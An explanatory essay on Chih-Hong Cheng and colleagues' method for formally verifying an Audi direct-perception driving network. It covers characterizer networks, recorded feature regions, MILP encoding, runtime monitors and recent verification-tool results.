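# Chih-Hong Cheng on the safety verification of direct-perception neural networks

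## Why a safety property of a camera network is hard to state

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as required on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Over the past decade researchers have extended verification from conventional software to neural networks. Networks that take camera images are hard to verify because a proof needs an exact statement of the requirement, and nobody knows how to write a condition such as "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed a way around this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* and tried it on a driving network that Audi had developed. The four-page paper appeared at the DATE conference on electronic design in 2020.

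Its first author, Chih-Hong Cheng, is a formal-methods researcher. He worked at fortiss (a research institute of the state of Bavaria), the car-parts maker DENSO and the Fraunhofer institute IKS before moving to Chalmers University of Technology in 2024. He is now professor for the safety and explainability of learning systems at the University of Oldenburg, according to the university's page *Chih-Hong Cheng*. He worked on the Audi network at fortiss, with funding from two industry projects, "Audi Verifiable AI" and DENSO's "Dependable AI for automotive systems".

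### Direct perception and the Audi network

A car that drives by camera has to turn images into steering commands, and engineers can divide that job in several ways. Most systems use what Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, called mediated perception. They detect the objects in the scene, such as cars, lane markings, signs and pedestrians, assemble them into a model of the surroundings, and then decide how to drive. At the other extreme, a single network can map the image directly to a steering angle. Chen and colleagues thought this too crude for traffic because human drivers who come up behind the same slow car may follow it or pass it on either side, so nearly identical training images end up with contradictory labels.

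*DeepDriving*'s own proposal, direct perception, lies in between. The network maps the image to a few quantities that a driving controller can use, called affordances. This saves a step, because the network outputs the distance to a car directly instead of drawing a box around the car and estimating the distance from the box. *DeepDriving* used 13 affordances, including the car's angle to the road, its distance from the lane markings and the distance to the cars ahead. The network was trained on 484,815 screenshots from a racing game. The controller was very simple. Its steering command was proportional to the car's angle to the road minus the ratio of its distance from the lane centre to the road width.

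The Audi network is of this kind. It computes the next waypoint for the car to follow, and the orientation, and serves as a hot standby, a backup that runs all the time beside a conventional mediated system. Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, recorded in varying weather and from different lanes. The operational design domain (ODD) of a driving function is the range of roads, weather and speeds for which engineers intend it. A proof about pictures from outside the ODD is of little use.

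### The verification question

An image is represented as a long list of pixel values, *in*, and the network's output is *f*(*in*). A safety claim combines an input property φ, which picks out the images of interest, with a risk condition ψ, which describes outputs that must never occur. Verification means checking whether any image with property φ produces an output that satisfies ψ. Such an image is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is safe under φ and ψ. In the paper's running example, φ is "the road bends strongly to the right" and ψ is "the output steers strongly to the left".

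The risk condition ψ is the easy part to state. It consists of linear inequalities that must all hold at once, and an engineer can write them down quickly when the network outputs only a few meaningful numbers. With invented figures, ψ might be *y* ≥ 2 and θ ≥ 10, where *y* is the waypoint's sideways offset in metres (positive to the left) and θ is the heading in degrees. Someone who considers either of these dangerous on its own would run the verification twice, once per inequality.

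Much of the wider literature states the output condition the other way round, as what should happen rather than what should not. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for instance, follows the usual practice of defining a specification as a predicate on inputs paired with a predicate on desired outputs. The verifier's search is the same: it looks for an input that satisfies the input predicate but produces an output that violates the output predicate.

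### Scale and specification

Cheng and colleagues saw two obstacles to answering the question for a network like Audi's: the network is too big for exact analysis, and nobody can write φ down.

One difficulty is scale. Most verification work deals with networks built from ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, *x*), so negative values become zero and positive values pass through unchanged. A proof has two cases to consider for each ReLU neuron, and *n* neurons give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Tools rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but computing time still rises steeply. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) sought the largest leftward velocity that a highway motion predictor with 84 input variables could output while another vehicle was on the car's left. With four layers of ten neurons, the computation took 5.4 seconds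 on a 12-core machine. With fifty neurons per layer, it took 13,351 seconds, nearly four hours. With sixty per layer, or 240 in total, the search for the maximum ran out of time, although the tool could still prove in about three hours that the velocity never exceeded 3 metres per second. A direct-perception network can have millions of neurons and take millions of pixels as input.

Tools have improved a lot since then. As late as 2023, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that the available methods hit a limit on either the number of neurons or the number of input dimensions free to vary. Two years later the field's annual tool competition, summarised by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, included an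 image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. Fewer than half of the teams voted to put it in the main track, so it is hardly routine. Bigger networks have also not brought richer claims about what the pictures show, since the properties to prove about this classifier were all that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture leave its classification unchanged.

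A network for which φ is easy to state shows what a richer claim requires. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Two earlier modules process the camera image, one drawing a bounding box around each vehicle and the other finding the boundaries of the car's own lane. The selection network has slots for up to ten boxes, and it outputs the number of the box to follow or reports that there is no target. If the detector has found eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the network should never choose either of them. "Boxes 9 and 10 are empty" is a linear constraint on the inputs, and "the network selects box 9 or 10" is a constraint on the output, which is enough to run a verifier.

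The condition is easy to write because every input number has a fixed meaning. The same is true of ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that is the oldest benchmark in the field. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the model example of a domain-specific property. The networks take five measurements as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds, so engineers could translate "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" into intervals on those five numbers.

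In the front-car example, the selection network's inputs have a clear meaning because an object detector earlier in the mediated pipeline has already converted the image into boxes. The proof takes the boxes as given. Whether eight boxes correspond to eight real vehicles depends on the detector, which takes pixels as input and is therefore subject to the full specification problem. Direct perception removes the intermediate stage, so an engineer no longer has the terms in which to state the condition.

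A road condition such as a right-hand bend is hard to define by constraining pixel values. A given pixel may show asphalt in one frame and the back of a lorry in the next, and the bend shifts across the image when the car changes lane and looks different in rain. More sophisticated linear inequalities would probably not help, because inequalities that must all hold together define a convex set, which contains the average of any two of its images. If the set included a bend at noon and a bend on a wet night seen from the next lane, it would also include a double exposure of the two, which no camera on the A9 would record.

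People can easily recognize whether an image has property φ, and the formal set-up in the 2019 paper reflects this. The set of images with φ is unknown, but a human can decide on sight whether any single image belongs to it. A solver cannot use this ability. It needs constraints that determine which images have φ, including images nobody has looked at.

The difficulty remains. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from almost the same requirement in plain language, that a controller should always predict a right turn if the image indicates one. In *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a tool for writing specifications, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues judged that stating what a network should do is "often impractical—if not impossible" when the inputs are images or text.

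### The usual substitutes

Because of this difficulty, most researchers have proved something else, usually local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if it gives the same output for *x* and for every image *x*′ within a small distance ε of *x*, meaning ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε. This property needs no φ, which is surely a large part of its appeal. Choosing *x* and ε completes the specification. Cheng and colleagues remarked in 2019 that the field relied largely on properties of this type, and Alberti and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025.

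This definition has to change for a direct-perception network, because the outputs are measurements and it would be unreasonable to require exactly the same number for two slightly different images. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) replaced "the same output" with "within a tolerance Δ of the correct label". The tolerance could come from a contract between a carmaker and its supplier, or from the variation in labelling. In very preliminary trials, two consecutive attempts to mark the centre of the lane on an image 1,280 pixels wide commonly differed by 10 pixels.

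Robustness is worth having, but it doesn't ensure that a network steers correctly around bends. If the network steers left on a photograph of a right-hand bend and is robust there, the proof shows that it also steers left on all the near-copies. Cheng's version of robustness compares the output with the label, so it rules out a confident mistake on a correctly labelled training image. It still covers only images close to those already collected.

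Those surroundings tend to be tiny. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network will really meet usually have no precise mathematical definition, so they are commonly approximated by small regions around each training example, whose size depends on the benchmark. One benchmark in the 2025 competition, for indoor robots, varies the position of the camera, which is closer to a physical change than pixel noise is. Kaulen and colleagues report a typical displacement of 0.00001 metres, or a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at motorway speed covers that distance in less than a microsecond. In practice, combining regions of that size will not cover "every strongly right-bending road in the ODD".

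The other option is to allow every possible image. Engineers commonly rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the input condition can be that each pixel lies in [0, 1]. Every tool accepts this condition, and the resulting set certainly contains every photograph of every bend.

If the only input condition is the pixel range, the input set includes images of every left-hand bend, where a working network should steer left. Any useful network therefore violates the property "never steer strongly left". Filtering out the left-hand bends would not be enough, because nearly all the images in the set are meaningless. Cheng and colleagues found that verification over this set always produced counterexamples, such as images without any texture, that experts rejected as too far from anything seen in practice.

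It seems right, as Cordeiro and colleagues argue, that there is no reason to demand any particular behaviour from a network on inputs it will never meet in normal operation. A solver that finds such an input has correctly solved the problem it was given, but the engineer still does not know whether a real motorway bend could trigger the same output.

A usable specification therefore needs a test that separates right-hand bends from other roads and a boundary that excludes images a car's camera would never record. Cheng and colleagues looked for both in the values of neurons close to the network's output instead of in the pixels, and they trained a second, much smaller network to recognise the bends.

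## Using a trained network to recognise the condition

The second network, the characterizer, takes as input the feature vector, which lists the values of the main network's neurons at some layer *l* near the output. In the paper's illustration, these are five neurons at layer 17. For an image *in* with feature vector *v*(*in*), the characterizer's output *h*(*v*(*in*)) is 1 if it detects the property φ, here "the road bends right", and 0 if it doesn't.

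Engineers build *h* by ordinary supervised learning. A person labels each training image 1 if the road bends right and 0 otherwise. Cheng and colleagues call this person an oracle, meaning that the labels count as correct by definition. Engineers then run the main network on the same images, save the feature vectors, and train *h* to predict each image's label from its vector. They continue until *h* classifies every training image correctly, which the paper calls perfect training.

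The idea came from zero-shot learning, where a classifier has to recognise classes that were missing from its training data. Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues (2009), in *Zero-shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, used semantic properties to do this. A system that can detect "striped" and "four-legged" may identify a zebra without having been trained on pictures of one. Cheng and colleagues borrowed the practice of training detectors for extra properties alongside a standard network, usually attached close to its output, although they had no unseen classes to name.

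With *h*, the verification question becomes whether any image has both *h*(*v*(*in*)) = 1 and an output that satisfies the risk condition ψ. A solver can work on this because *h* is a network, which can be written as a formula, however long. Both conditions depend on the image only through its feature vector, so the pixels can be left out of the question.

### The assumption of perfect generalization

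The new question has the same answer as the original one if, for every possible input *in*, *h*(*v*(*in*)) = 1 exactly when *in* has property φ. Cheng and colleagues call this perfect generalization. They assume that a characterizer that is right on all the training images is also right on the complete input space.

Perfect accuracy on the training set gives little support for this, because a large enough classifier can memorise the set, provided that no two images with different labels have the same feature vector. Also, most of the complete input space consists of meaningless images that look like television static, and nobody can say whether the road bends right in such an image.

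One could decide that all such images lack φ. The characterizer would then have to output 0 for all of them, although training on motorway pictures does not prepare it for static. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023) suggests that it would fail. The researchers generated artificial images and sounds whose activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a natural image or sound. When they matched a late stage, people often could not recognise the result. If the same is true of a driving network, some meaningless patterns have almost the same feature vector as a right-hand bend, and *h* outputs 1 for both.

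That error does little harm, since the proof then covers some images of static as well as the images of bends. The safety claim needs only the weaker assumption that *h* outputs 1 on every image with φ that the camera could record within the ODD.

A more serious difficulty arises when the network maps an image with φ and an image without it to the same feature vector. The characterizer then receives the same input for both and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. More training data or a larger characterizer cannot fix this.

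Researchers have produced such pairs, or close approximations, for image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that they could run backwards, from internal values to the image. They combined the 1,000 class scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of another and computed the corresponding image. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. For an ordinary classifier, which cannot be run backwards, they used a search to find similar images with approximately matching scores.

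Those experiments matched the network's final scores, but a characterizer can be attached a few layers earlier. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that works at any chosen layer. It changes a picture within a fixed limit per pixel until the activations at that layer resemble those of a picture from another class. Perfect generalization, taken literally, is therefore almost certainly false for any network of this kind. However, a car on the A9 is unlikely to encounter such manufactured images. Whether ordinary motorway pictures with and without a property can also have similar activations depends on the property.

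### When the features lack the information

When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characterizer for traffic in adjacent lanes, the resulting classifier did almost no better than random guessing. They gave no accuracy figures for this characterizer or for the one that recognises bends, and did not say whether the near-random results occurred on training images or on new ones. The construction breaks down in both cases, because perfect training fails in the first and perfect generalization fails in the second.

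Their explanation draws on the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network trained to predict something gradually discards input information that is irrelevant to the prediction. A bend changes where the Audi network should place the next waypoint, so some information about the bend must reach the last layer. A lorry in the next lane usually doesn't affect the waypoint, because the car stays in its own lane, so information about the lorry need not reach the late layers.

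The theory is contested. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that three of its claims do not hold in general: that training has a separate compression phase, that this phase is why networks generalise, and that randomness in the training procedure causes the compression. But the explanation of the coin flip depends only on the loss of irrelevant information, and in the updated version of the paper Saxe and colleagues confirmed that hidden layers do compress the part of the input that is irrelevant to the task.

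Later work on regression networks, which output measurements instead of classes, fits the Audi case more closely. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks on several datasets, including one for predicting speed and steering angle from simulated driving images. By the end of training, the feature vectors at the last layer had collapsed into a space with only as many dimensions as the network had outputs, which was two for the driving task. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, found that layers below the last one also collapsed on driving images. They define a collapsed layer as one that contains information about the target and nothing else.

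Both teams found that collapse depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. In Rangamani and Unal's driving experiment, only the strongest weight decay they tested produced collapse, although networks trained with weaker settings also predicted well. Cheng and colleagues did not report how Audi trained its network, so we can't tell whether it collapsed. If it did, a characterizer near the output could recognise only properties that show in the waypoint and orientation.

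A coin-flip result doesn't prove that the information is gone. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the accuracy of a small network trained on another network's features also depends on the small network's own capacity. A larger characterizer might have found the lorry. Attaching the characterizer to an earlier layer might also help. Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of each layer's input they could reconstruct from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly all in the first layer that combines neighbouring positions to between 10% and 40% in the last such layer. But if engineers attach the characterizer earlier, the proof has to cover every layer after it, which takes more computing time.

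For such properties, Cheng and colleagues gave up on a proof and looked for a counterexample, either by collecting more data or by adversarial perturbation. Collecting data is promising because if the feature vector carries no information about adjacent traffic, the network's output can't depend on that traffic. Suppose ψ is "steers far left" and the network sometimes steers far left on an empty road. It will then do so about as often with a car alongside, so enough recordings should eventually include a case. With adversarial perturbation, engineers start from a picture with a car in the next lane and change the pixels slightly until the output satisfies ψ. The car is still visible, so the picture still has property φ. Either method can show that the network is unsafe, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that it is safe.

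### The cost of a missed image

Most characterizers will presumably do better than chance but still make mistakes. To account for these mistakes, Cheng and colleagues assigned a probability to each of the four combinations of the characterizer's answer and the truth. This table uses their letters with invented numbers.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| *h* outputs 1 | α = 0.18 | β = 0.03 |
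| *h* outputs 0 | γ = 0.02 | 1 − α − β − γ = 0.77 |

The proof covers the top row, where *h* outputs 1. It should also cover the images in the γ cell, which show right-hand bends, but *h* outputs 0 for them, so the solver leaves them out. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only a statistical guarantee, with probability 1 − γ, which is 98% in the example.

They add the condition that any training image of a right-hand bend that *h* misses must be safe, meaning that the main network's output on it does not satisfy ψ. Engineers can check this by running the network on each missed image. The check rules out known failures among the missed images, but it does not cover bends that nobody has photographed.

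The 98% counts all images, including the many with no right-hand bend, about which the safety claim says nothing. Out of 10,000 images, 2,000 show a right-hand bend. The characterizer recognises 1,800 of them and misses 200. The share of bends that escape the proof is

γ / (α + γ) = 0.02 / 0.20 = 10%.

If all the missed images were dangerous, the network could steer far left on 10% of right-hand bends, and the guarantee would still be 98%. The 10% is surely more relevant to an engineer who wants to know how the car behaves in bends.

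The gap widens when the condition is rare. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a strong right-hand bend, and a useless characterizer always outputs 0. Then γ = 0.001 and the guarantee is 99.9%. The proof succeeds trivially because it has no cases to cover, and it leaves out every bend.

Errors of the β kind are much less worrying because they never hide a dangerous bend. They occur when *h* outputs 1 on an image without a right-hand bend, so the proof covers that image unnecessarily. If the proof succeeds, the network is safe on these extra images as well as on the bends that *h* recognised. If it fails, the cause may be a left-hand bend included by mistake, where steering left is correct. The engineer then has a false alarm and no proof. A cautious engineer might lower the threshold at which *h* outputs 1, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses. With a coin-flip characterizer,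 though, removing nearly all the misses means outputting 1 for nearly every image, so the condition φ barely restricts the proof.

All this depends on knowing γ. It can't be estimated from the training images, because perfect training makes γ zero on them. Engineers need new images with human labels, covering the roads, weather and lanes of the ODD in roughly the proportions the car will meet. A γ measured in dry weather may be far too low for rain. By a standard rule of thumb, if someone checks *n* independent right-hand bends and the characterizer misses none, the true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 bends. Consecutive video frames of one bend don't count as independent because they are nearly identical. The stretch of the A9 in the Audi data may not have that many bends.

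### Two readings of the same features

Even a good estimate of γ does not show which images the characterizer misses, and there is reason to expect that they include the ones the main network handles worst. The characterizer and the last layers of the main network work from the same feature vector. Suppose the road bends to the right, but the early layers produce a feature vector like those of straight roads, perhaps because a wet surface hides the markings. The last layers then compute a waypoint for a straight road, and the characterizer may well output 0. If it does, the same feature vector that sends the car the wrong way also excludes the image from the proof.

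In the example of 10,000 images, the network might steer far left on 50 of the 2,000 right-hand bends. If the characterizer's misses fell at random, about 5 of the 50 would escape the proof. The feature vectors of the other 45 would be violations, so the proof would rightly fail. But if the fault lies in the shared features, all 50 could be among the 200 misses, and the proof could then succeed with the same γ and the same 98%. The proviso about missed training images would expose only those of the 50 that were in the training set.

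This makes the proved statement weaker than it sounds. It means that whenever *h* classifies the features as a right-hand bend, the last layers do not output a far-left steering command. Both use the same features, so both can be wrong about the road. In the extreme case of full collapse, the feature vector would contain little besides the output, so "*h* outputs 1" could roughly mean "the network is steering right". A proof that the network never steers far left under that condition would establish almost nothing. To reduce the danger of shared errors, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend training the recognising network separately, on different data.

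However, people label the characterizer's training images, so it does not simply copy the main network's judgement. If the main network steers left on a training image of a right-hand bend, the label is still 1, and perfect training makes *h* output 1, provided the image's feature vector differs at least slightly from those of images labelled 0. The proof can therefore catch one kind of fault, where the early layers register the bend but the last layers turn it into the wrong waypoint. It covers every feature vector in its region, including combinations of values that no test image produced.

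If an engineer cannot train *h* to separate two groups of images, the network's features may not distinguish them. That may be acceptable for lorries in the next lane if the network only has to follow its own lane, but if it happened with bends, it would be a reason to distrust the network before anyone attempted a proof.

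## Proving the last layers safe and monitoring the assumption

A characterizer lets engineers leave both the pixels and the early layers out of the proof. The solver looks for a feature vector at layer *l* that makes the characterizer output 1 and the remaining layers produce an output that satisfies ψ. If no such vector exists, the network is safe, as long as the characterizer recognises every image with property φ.

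The solver can skip the early layers without missing a dangerous image, provided it searches a set that contains every feature vector an image can produce at layer *l*. If the network steered far left on a bend that the characterizer recognised, that image's feature vector would be in the set and would violate the property. The method is therefore sound under its stated assumptions, meaning that it never declares a false property proved.

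The reverse doesn't hold, because a violating feature vector may not correspond to any image. Suppose two neurons both respond to the right-hand lane marking. Perhaps no image makes one high and the other zero, but a solver that analyzes only the last layers can still try that combination. If it finds a violation there, the proof fails, and the engineer still doesn't know whether the network is unsafe. Whether the proof succeeds can therefore depend on which vectors the solver is allowed to try.

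### Which feature vectors to search

Cheng and colleagues begin with the largest possible set, every list of *d* real numbers, where *d* is the number of neurons at layer *l*. They prove in Lemma 1 that the network is safe if the solver finds no violation in this set, since every feature vector belongs to it. But the solver may then set a neuron to a million, and few useful properties will hold for values that extreme.

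Lemma 2 replaces this set with a smaller one, *S*, that still contains the feature vector of every possible input. *S* is called an over-approximation because it may also contain vectors that no input produces. Engineers can compute it by abstract interpretation, which in its simplest form starts from the range of each pixel and calculates the range of each neuron's values layer by layer.

The ranges quickly become too wide. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1.1. Three neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂), ReLU(−2*x*₁ + *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and a fourth applies ReLU to twice the first plus twice the second minus the third. The first two neurons can each reach 3.1 and the third can be 0, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.4 for the fourth. The true maximum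 is 6.2, because the first neuron is large when *x*₁ is high and *x*₂ is low, while the second is large when *x*₁ is low and *x*₂ is high. They cannot both reach 3.1 at once, but interval arithmetic treats their ranges as independent.

More refined methods track some of these relations, but Cheng and colleagues still thought it hard to get useful results from any of them for a deep perception network if the only input condition was the pixel range. Even a perfectly computed *S* would include the feature vectors of images that look like static.

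Their practical alternative is the recorded region, S̃. Engineers run the network on all the training images, save the feature vectors, and enclose them in a simple shape. The simplest is a box, which stores each neuron's smallest and largest values. In the paper's illustration, a neuron whose recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6 gets the interval [−0.1, 0.6]. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, add a small adjustable margin at both ends.

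A new image can produce a feature vector outside S̃, so a proof over S̃ holds only while the feature vectors stay in this recorded region. A proof that depends on a stated assumption like this is called an assume-guarantee proof. A runtime monitor checks the assumption during driving and warns when a vector falls outside the region. If the region is a box, the check takes two comparisons per neuron, which is negligible computation compared with running the network.

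### Turning the last layers into constraints

Cheng and colleagues searched for violations with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), a method for solving linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the network translates directly into such constraints. A weighted sum is a linear equation, and so is batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies each value by a fixed number and adds another. The risk condition ψ is defined by linear inequalities.

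A ReLU neuron, *z* = max(0, *x*), needs one extra variable *b*, which must be 0 or 1. If *x* lies between a negative lower limit *L* and a positive upper limit *U*, four inequalities are enough:

*z* ≥ 0,  *z* ≥ *x*,  *z* ≤ *U*·*b*,  *z* ≤ *x* − *L*·(1 − *b*).

When *b* = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force *z* to equal *x*, and the first ensures that *x* isn't negative. When *b* = 0, the first and third force *z* to be 0, and the second ensures that *x* isn't positive. Engineers call this the big-M encoding, after the large constants used for *L* and *U*.

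The constants come from the starting set. This is another reason to avoid Lemma 1, because without limits on the features there are no limits on *x*. A tight starting set also leaves fewer cases to check, since if *x* can't be negative anywhere in the set, then *z* = *x* and the neuron needs no *b*. *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Cutting off the early layers removes most of the *b* variables.

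The characterizer is a small network too, so its neurons go into the same list of constraints, with one more inequality requiring its output to be 1. The solver then either returns a violating feature vector or proves that none exists. For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues adapted *nn-dependability-kit*, the toolkit from the front-car example, to read TensorFlow models.

### A worked example

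An invented network with two features shows how much the shape of the region matters. In the training data, *n*₁ ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 and *n*₂ from 0 to 0.8. The characterizer outputs 1, meaning "the road bends right", when *n*₁ ≥ 0.4. The last layer computes the steering value *y* = 2*n*₂ − *n*₁. Negative values mean left, and "far left" means *y* ≤ −0.5.

The box contains the point *n*₁ = 0.6, *n*₂ = 0. The proof fails because the characterizer detects a right-hand bend at that point, but *y* is −0.6, which is far left.

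An engineer looks at the recordings again and finds that *n*₂ is never much smaller than *n*₁. The difference *n*₂ − *n*₁ is always at least −0.3. Adding this inequality to the region excludes the violating point, where the difference is −0.6. Since *y* can also be written as 2(*n*₂ − *n*₁) + *n*₁, its smallest value on a recognised bend is now

2 × (−0.3) + 0.4 = −0.2.

This is well short of far left, so the proof succeeds. The monitor now also has to check the difference, because the proof depends on it.

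The engineer might then try to prove that the network never steers straight on a right-hand bend, with "straight" meaning −0.1 ≤ *y* ≤ 0.1. The proof fails because *y* = 0 at *n*₁ = 0.5, *n*₂ = 0.25. This point lies inside the box and the difference is −0.25, so the region contains it. Some stretch of road may produce these features. If none does, a tighter region could exclude them.

### What the Audi proofs covered

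The results on the Audi network were similar. Cheng and colleagues conditionally proved some properties, including that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight on such a road. In some cases the box was too coarse, so they also had to record the differences between adjacent neurons.

Adjacent differences take little computation, since one instruction in a numerical library computes all of them. A layer of 100 neurons has 99 adjacent differences, compared with 4,950 differences between all possible pairs. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so neighbours are no more likely to be related than any other two. Recording differences for more pairs might well have made it possible to prove more.

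Cheng and colleagues suspected that the "straight" property failed because of an inherent limitation of the network. They may be right, but the property is also much more demanding than the "far left" one. The recorded region is convex, so if it contains the feature vectors of a straight road and of a right-hand bend, it contains everything on the line between them. Along that line, the characterizer switches from 0 to 1 while the steering changes gradually from straight to right. The property holds only if the steering has already left the straight range when the characterizer switches. Even a good network may fail this on a gentle bend, where the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead. The "far left" property leaves a wide margin because even straight steering is well outside the far-left range.

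The four-page paper doesn't give the size of the network, the number of neurons at the cut, the solver's running time or the characterizer's accuracy. It also doesn't report how often the monitor would warn on new recordings. That omission seems the most serious, because the proof doesn't cover any frame that triggers a warning. The training images can't be used to estimate this rate, because the region is built to enclose all of them.

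### What the monitor can detect

The correct waypoint isn't available while a car is driving, so a monitor can't check the output against it and can only detect unfamiliar features. In the worked example, a frame with *n*₁ = 0.7 and *n*₂ = 0.6 triggers a warning because *n*₁ is above its recorded maximum, although *y* = 0.5 may be right for the bend. A frame with *n*₁ = 0.5 and *n*₂ = 0.25 triggers no warning, and the car goes straight on. The monitor also gives no warning if the early layers produce the features of an ordinary straight road when the road bends, because those features are familiar.

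An earlier monitor gives some idea of how many errors can go unnoticed. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, trained a classifier for handwritten digits and recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each correctly classified training image. The classifier got 119 of every 10,000 validation images wrong. When the monitor warned about every unrecorded pattern, it caught about 82 of these errors but also flagged about 684 correctly classified images. When it accepted patterns that differed from a recorded one in up to two neurons, it gave only about 60 warnings, but it caught just 19 of the 119 errors because the rest had patterns within that limit. A steering network may behave differently, but there's no obvious reason to expect its errors to be much easier to catch.

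Widening the recorded region reduces warnings, but the monitor then misses more inputs it should flag, and the solver has more vectors in which to find a violation. An alternative is to group the recorded vectors into clusters and put a separate box around each, which leaves out the empty space between them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe this as a way to improve the monitor. It should also help the proof, though the solver would have to run once per box.

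In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) found that slight changes in daylight on a laboratory race track were enough to push feature vectors out of the region and cause false alarms. To build a robust monitor that allows for such changes, engineers take each training image and compute the range that every feature could reach if the input, or the output of a chosen early layer, changed by up to Δ in each value. They then enclose these ranges instead of the single recorded vectors. The monitor therefore never warns about an input that is within Δ of a training image at the chosen layer.

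In Cheng's preliminary trial, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate as before. At ten frames per second, 0.125% is one false alarm every 80 seconds on average, which is surely still too many for a car on the road. Some monitors with no false alarms were of little use because they hardly ever warned.

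### After a warning or a retraining

When the monitor issues a warning, the car can switch to a reduced function or drive more cautiously. The engineers then have to examine the frame that triggered it. If the frame shows a road and weather inside the ODD, the recorded region should have included it, so they have to enlarge the region and prove the property again. They also retrain networks regularly, and each retraining invalidates the old proof.

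Cheng and Yan worked out how to reuse the old proof in both cases. The first verification stores a set of possible values for every layer. Each stored set, passed through the next layer, falls within the next stored set, and the last one contains only safe outputs. When the region grows, engineers can check the first two layers alone. If these still map the enlarged region into the second stored set, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. In their small example, the stored limit for the fourth neuron was 12. Interval arithmetic gives an inconclusive bound of 12.4, but an exact solver finds that the true maximum is 6.2, which is within the limit.

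A second shortcut uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Suppose the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new inputs lie within 0.02 of the old region, and the constant is 100. The output can then move by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. If every output from −10 to 10 is safe, no further proof is needed. For a retrained network, engineers can check each layer separately against the stored sets and run these checks in parallel.

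Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. Its network took a 224 × 224 pixel image and output the horizontal position of the next waypoint in that image. The proof began at the flattened output of the convolutional layers, largely because the verification tools of the time couldn't handle the whole network. They used no characterizer, so the property had to hold for every feature vector in the region, not only those representing bends.

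| Change | Time to recheck, as a share of the original verification |
|---|---|
| Enlarged region, same network | 0.16% to 5.27% |
| Retrained network | 4.19% to 37.52% |

The figures for retrained networks include only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computing effort was higher. The 37.52% figure is for a network whose original verification had been quick, which left less time to save.

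These savings depended on freezing the convolutional layers during retraining, so that all the networks shared the same features. If engineers retrain the early layers too, the same picture produces a different feature vector, and they need to record a new region first. With the method for the Audi network, they would also need to retrain the characterizer. Even if they only enlarged the region, they would have to check that the characterizer is right about the new images.

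### What verification tools can handle now

Verification tools no longer have to cut a network merely because it is large. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters. The classifier's benchmark has moved into the competition's main track since 2025. The properties still concern changes to the pixels of one particular picture.

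Size is a poor guide to difficulty, however. The best tool settled 38 of 60 robustness properties of classifiers for small images, a set the organisers had chosen to include many hard cases. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of traffic-sign classifiers, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one.

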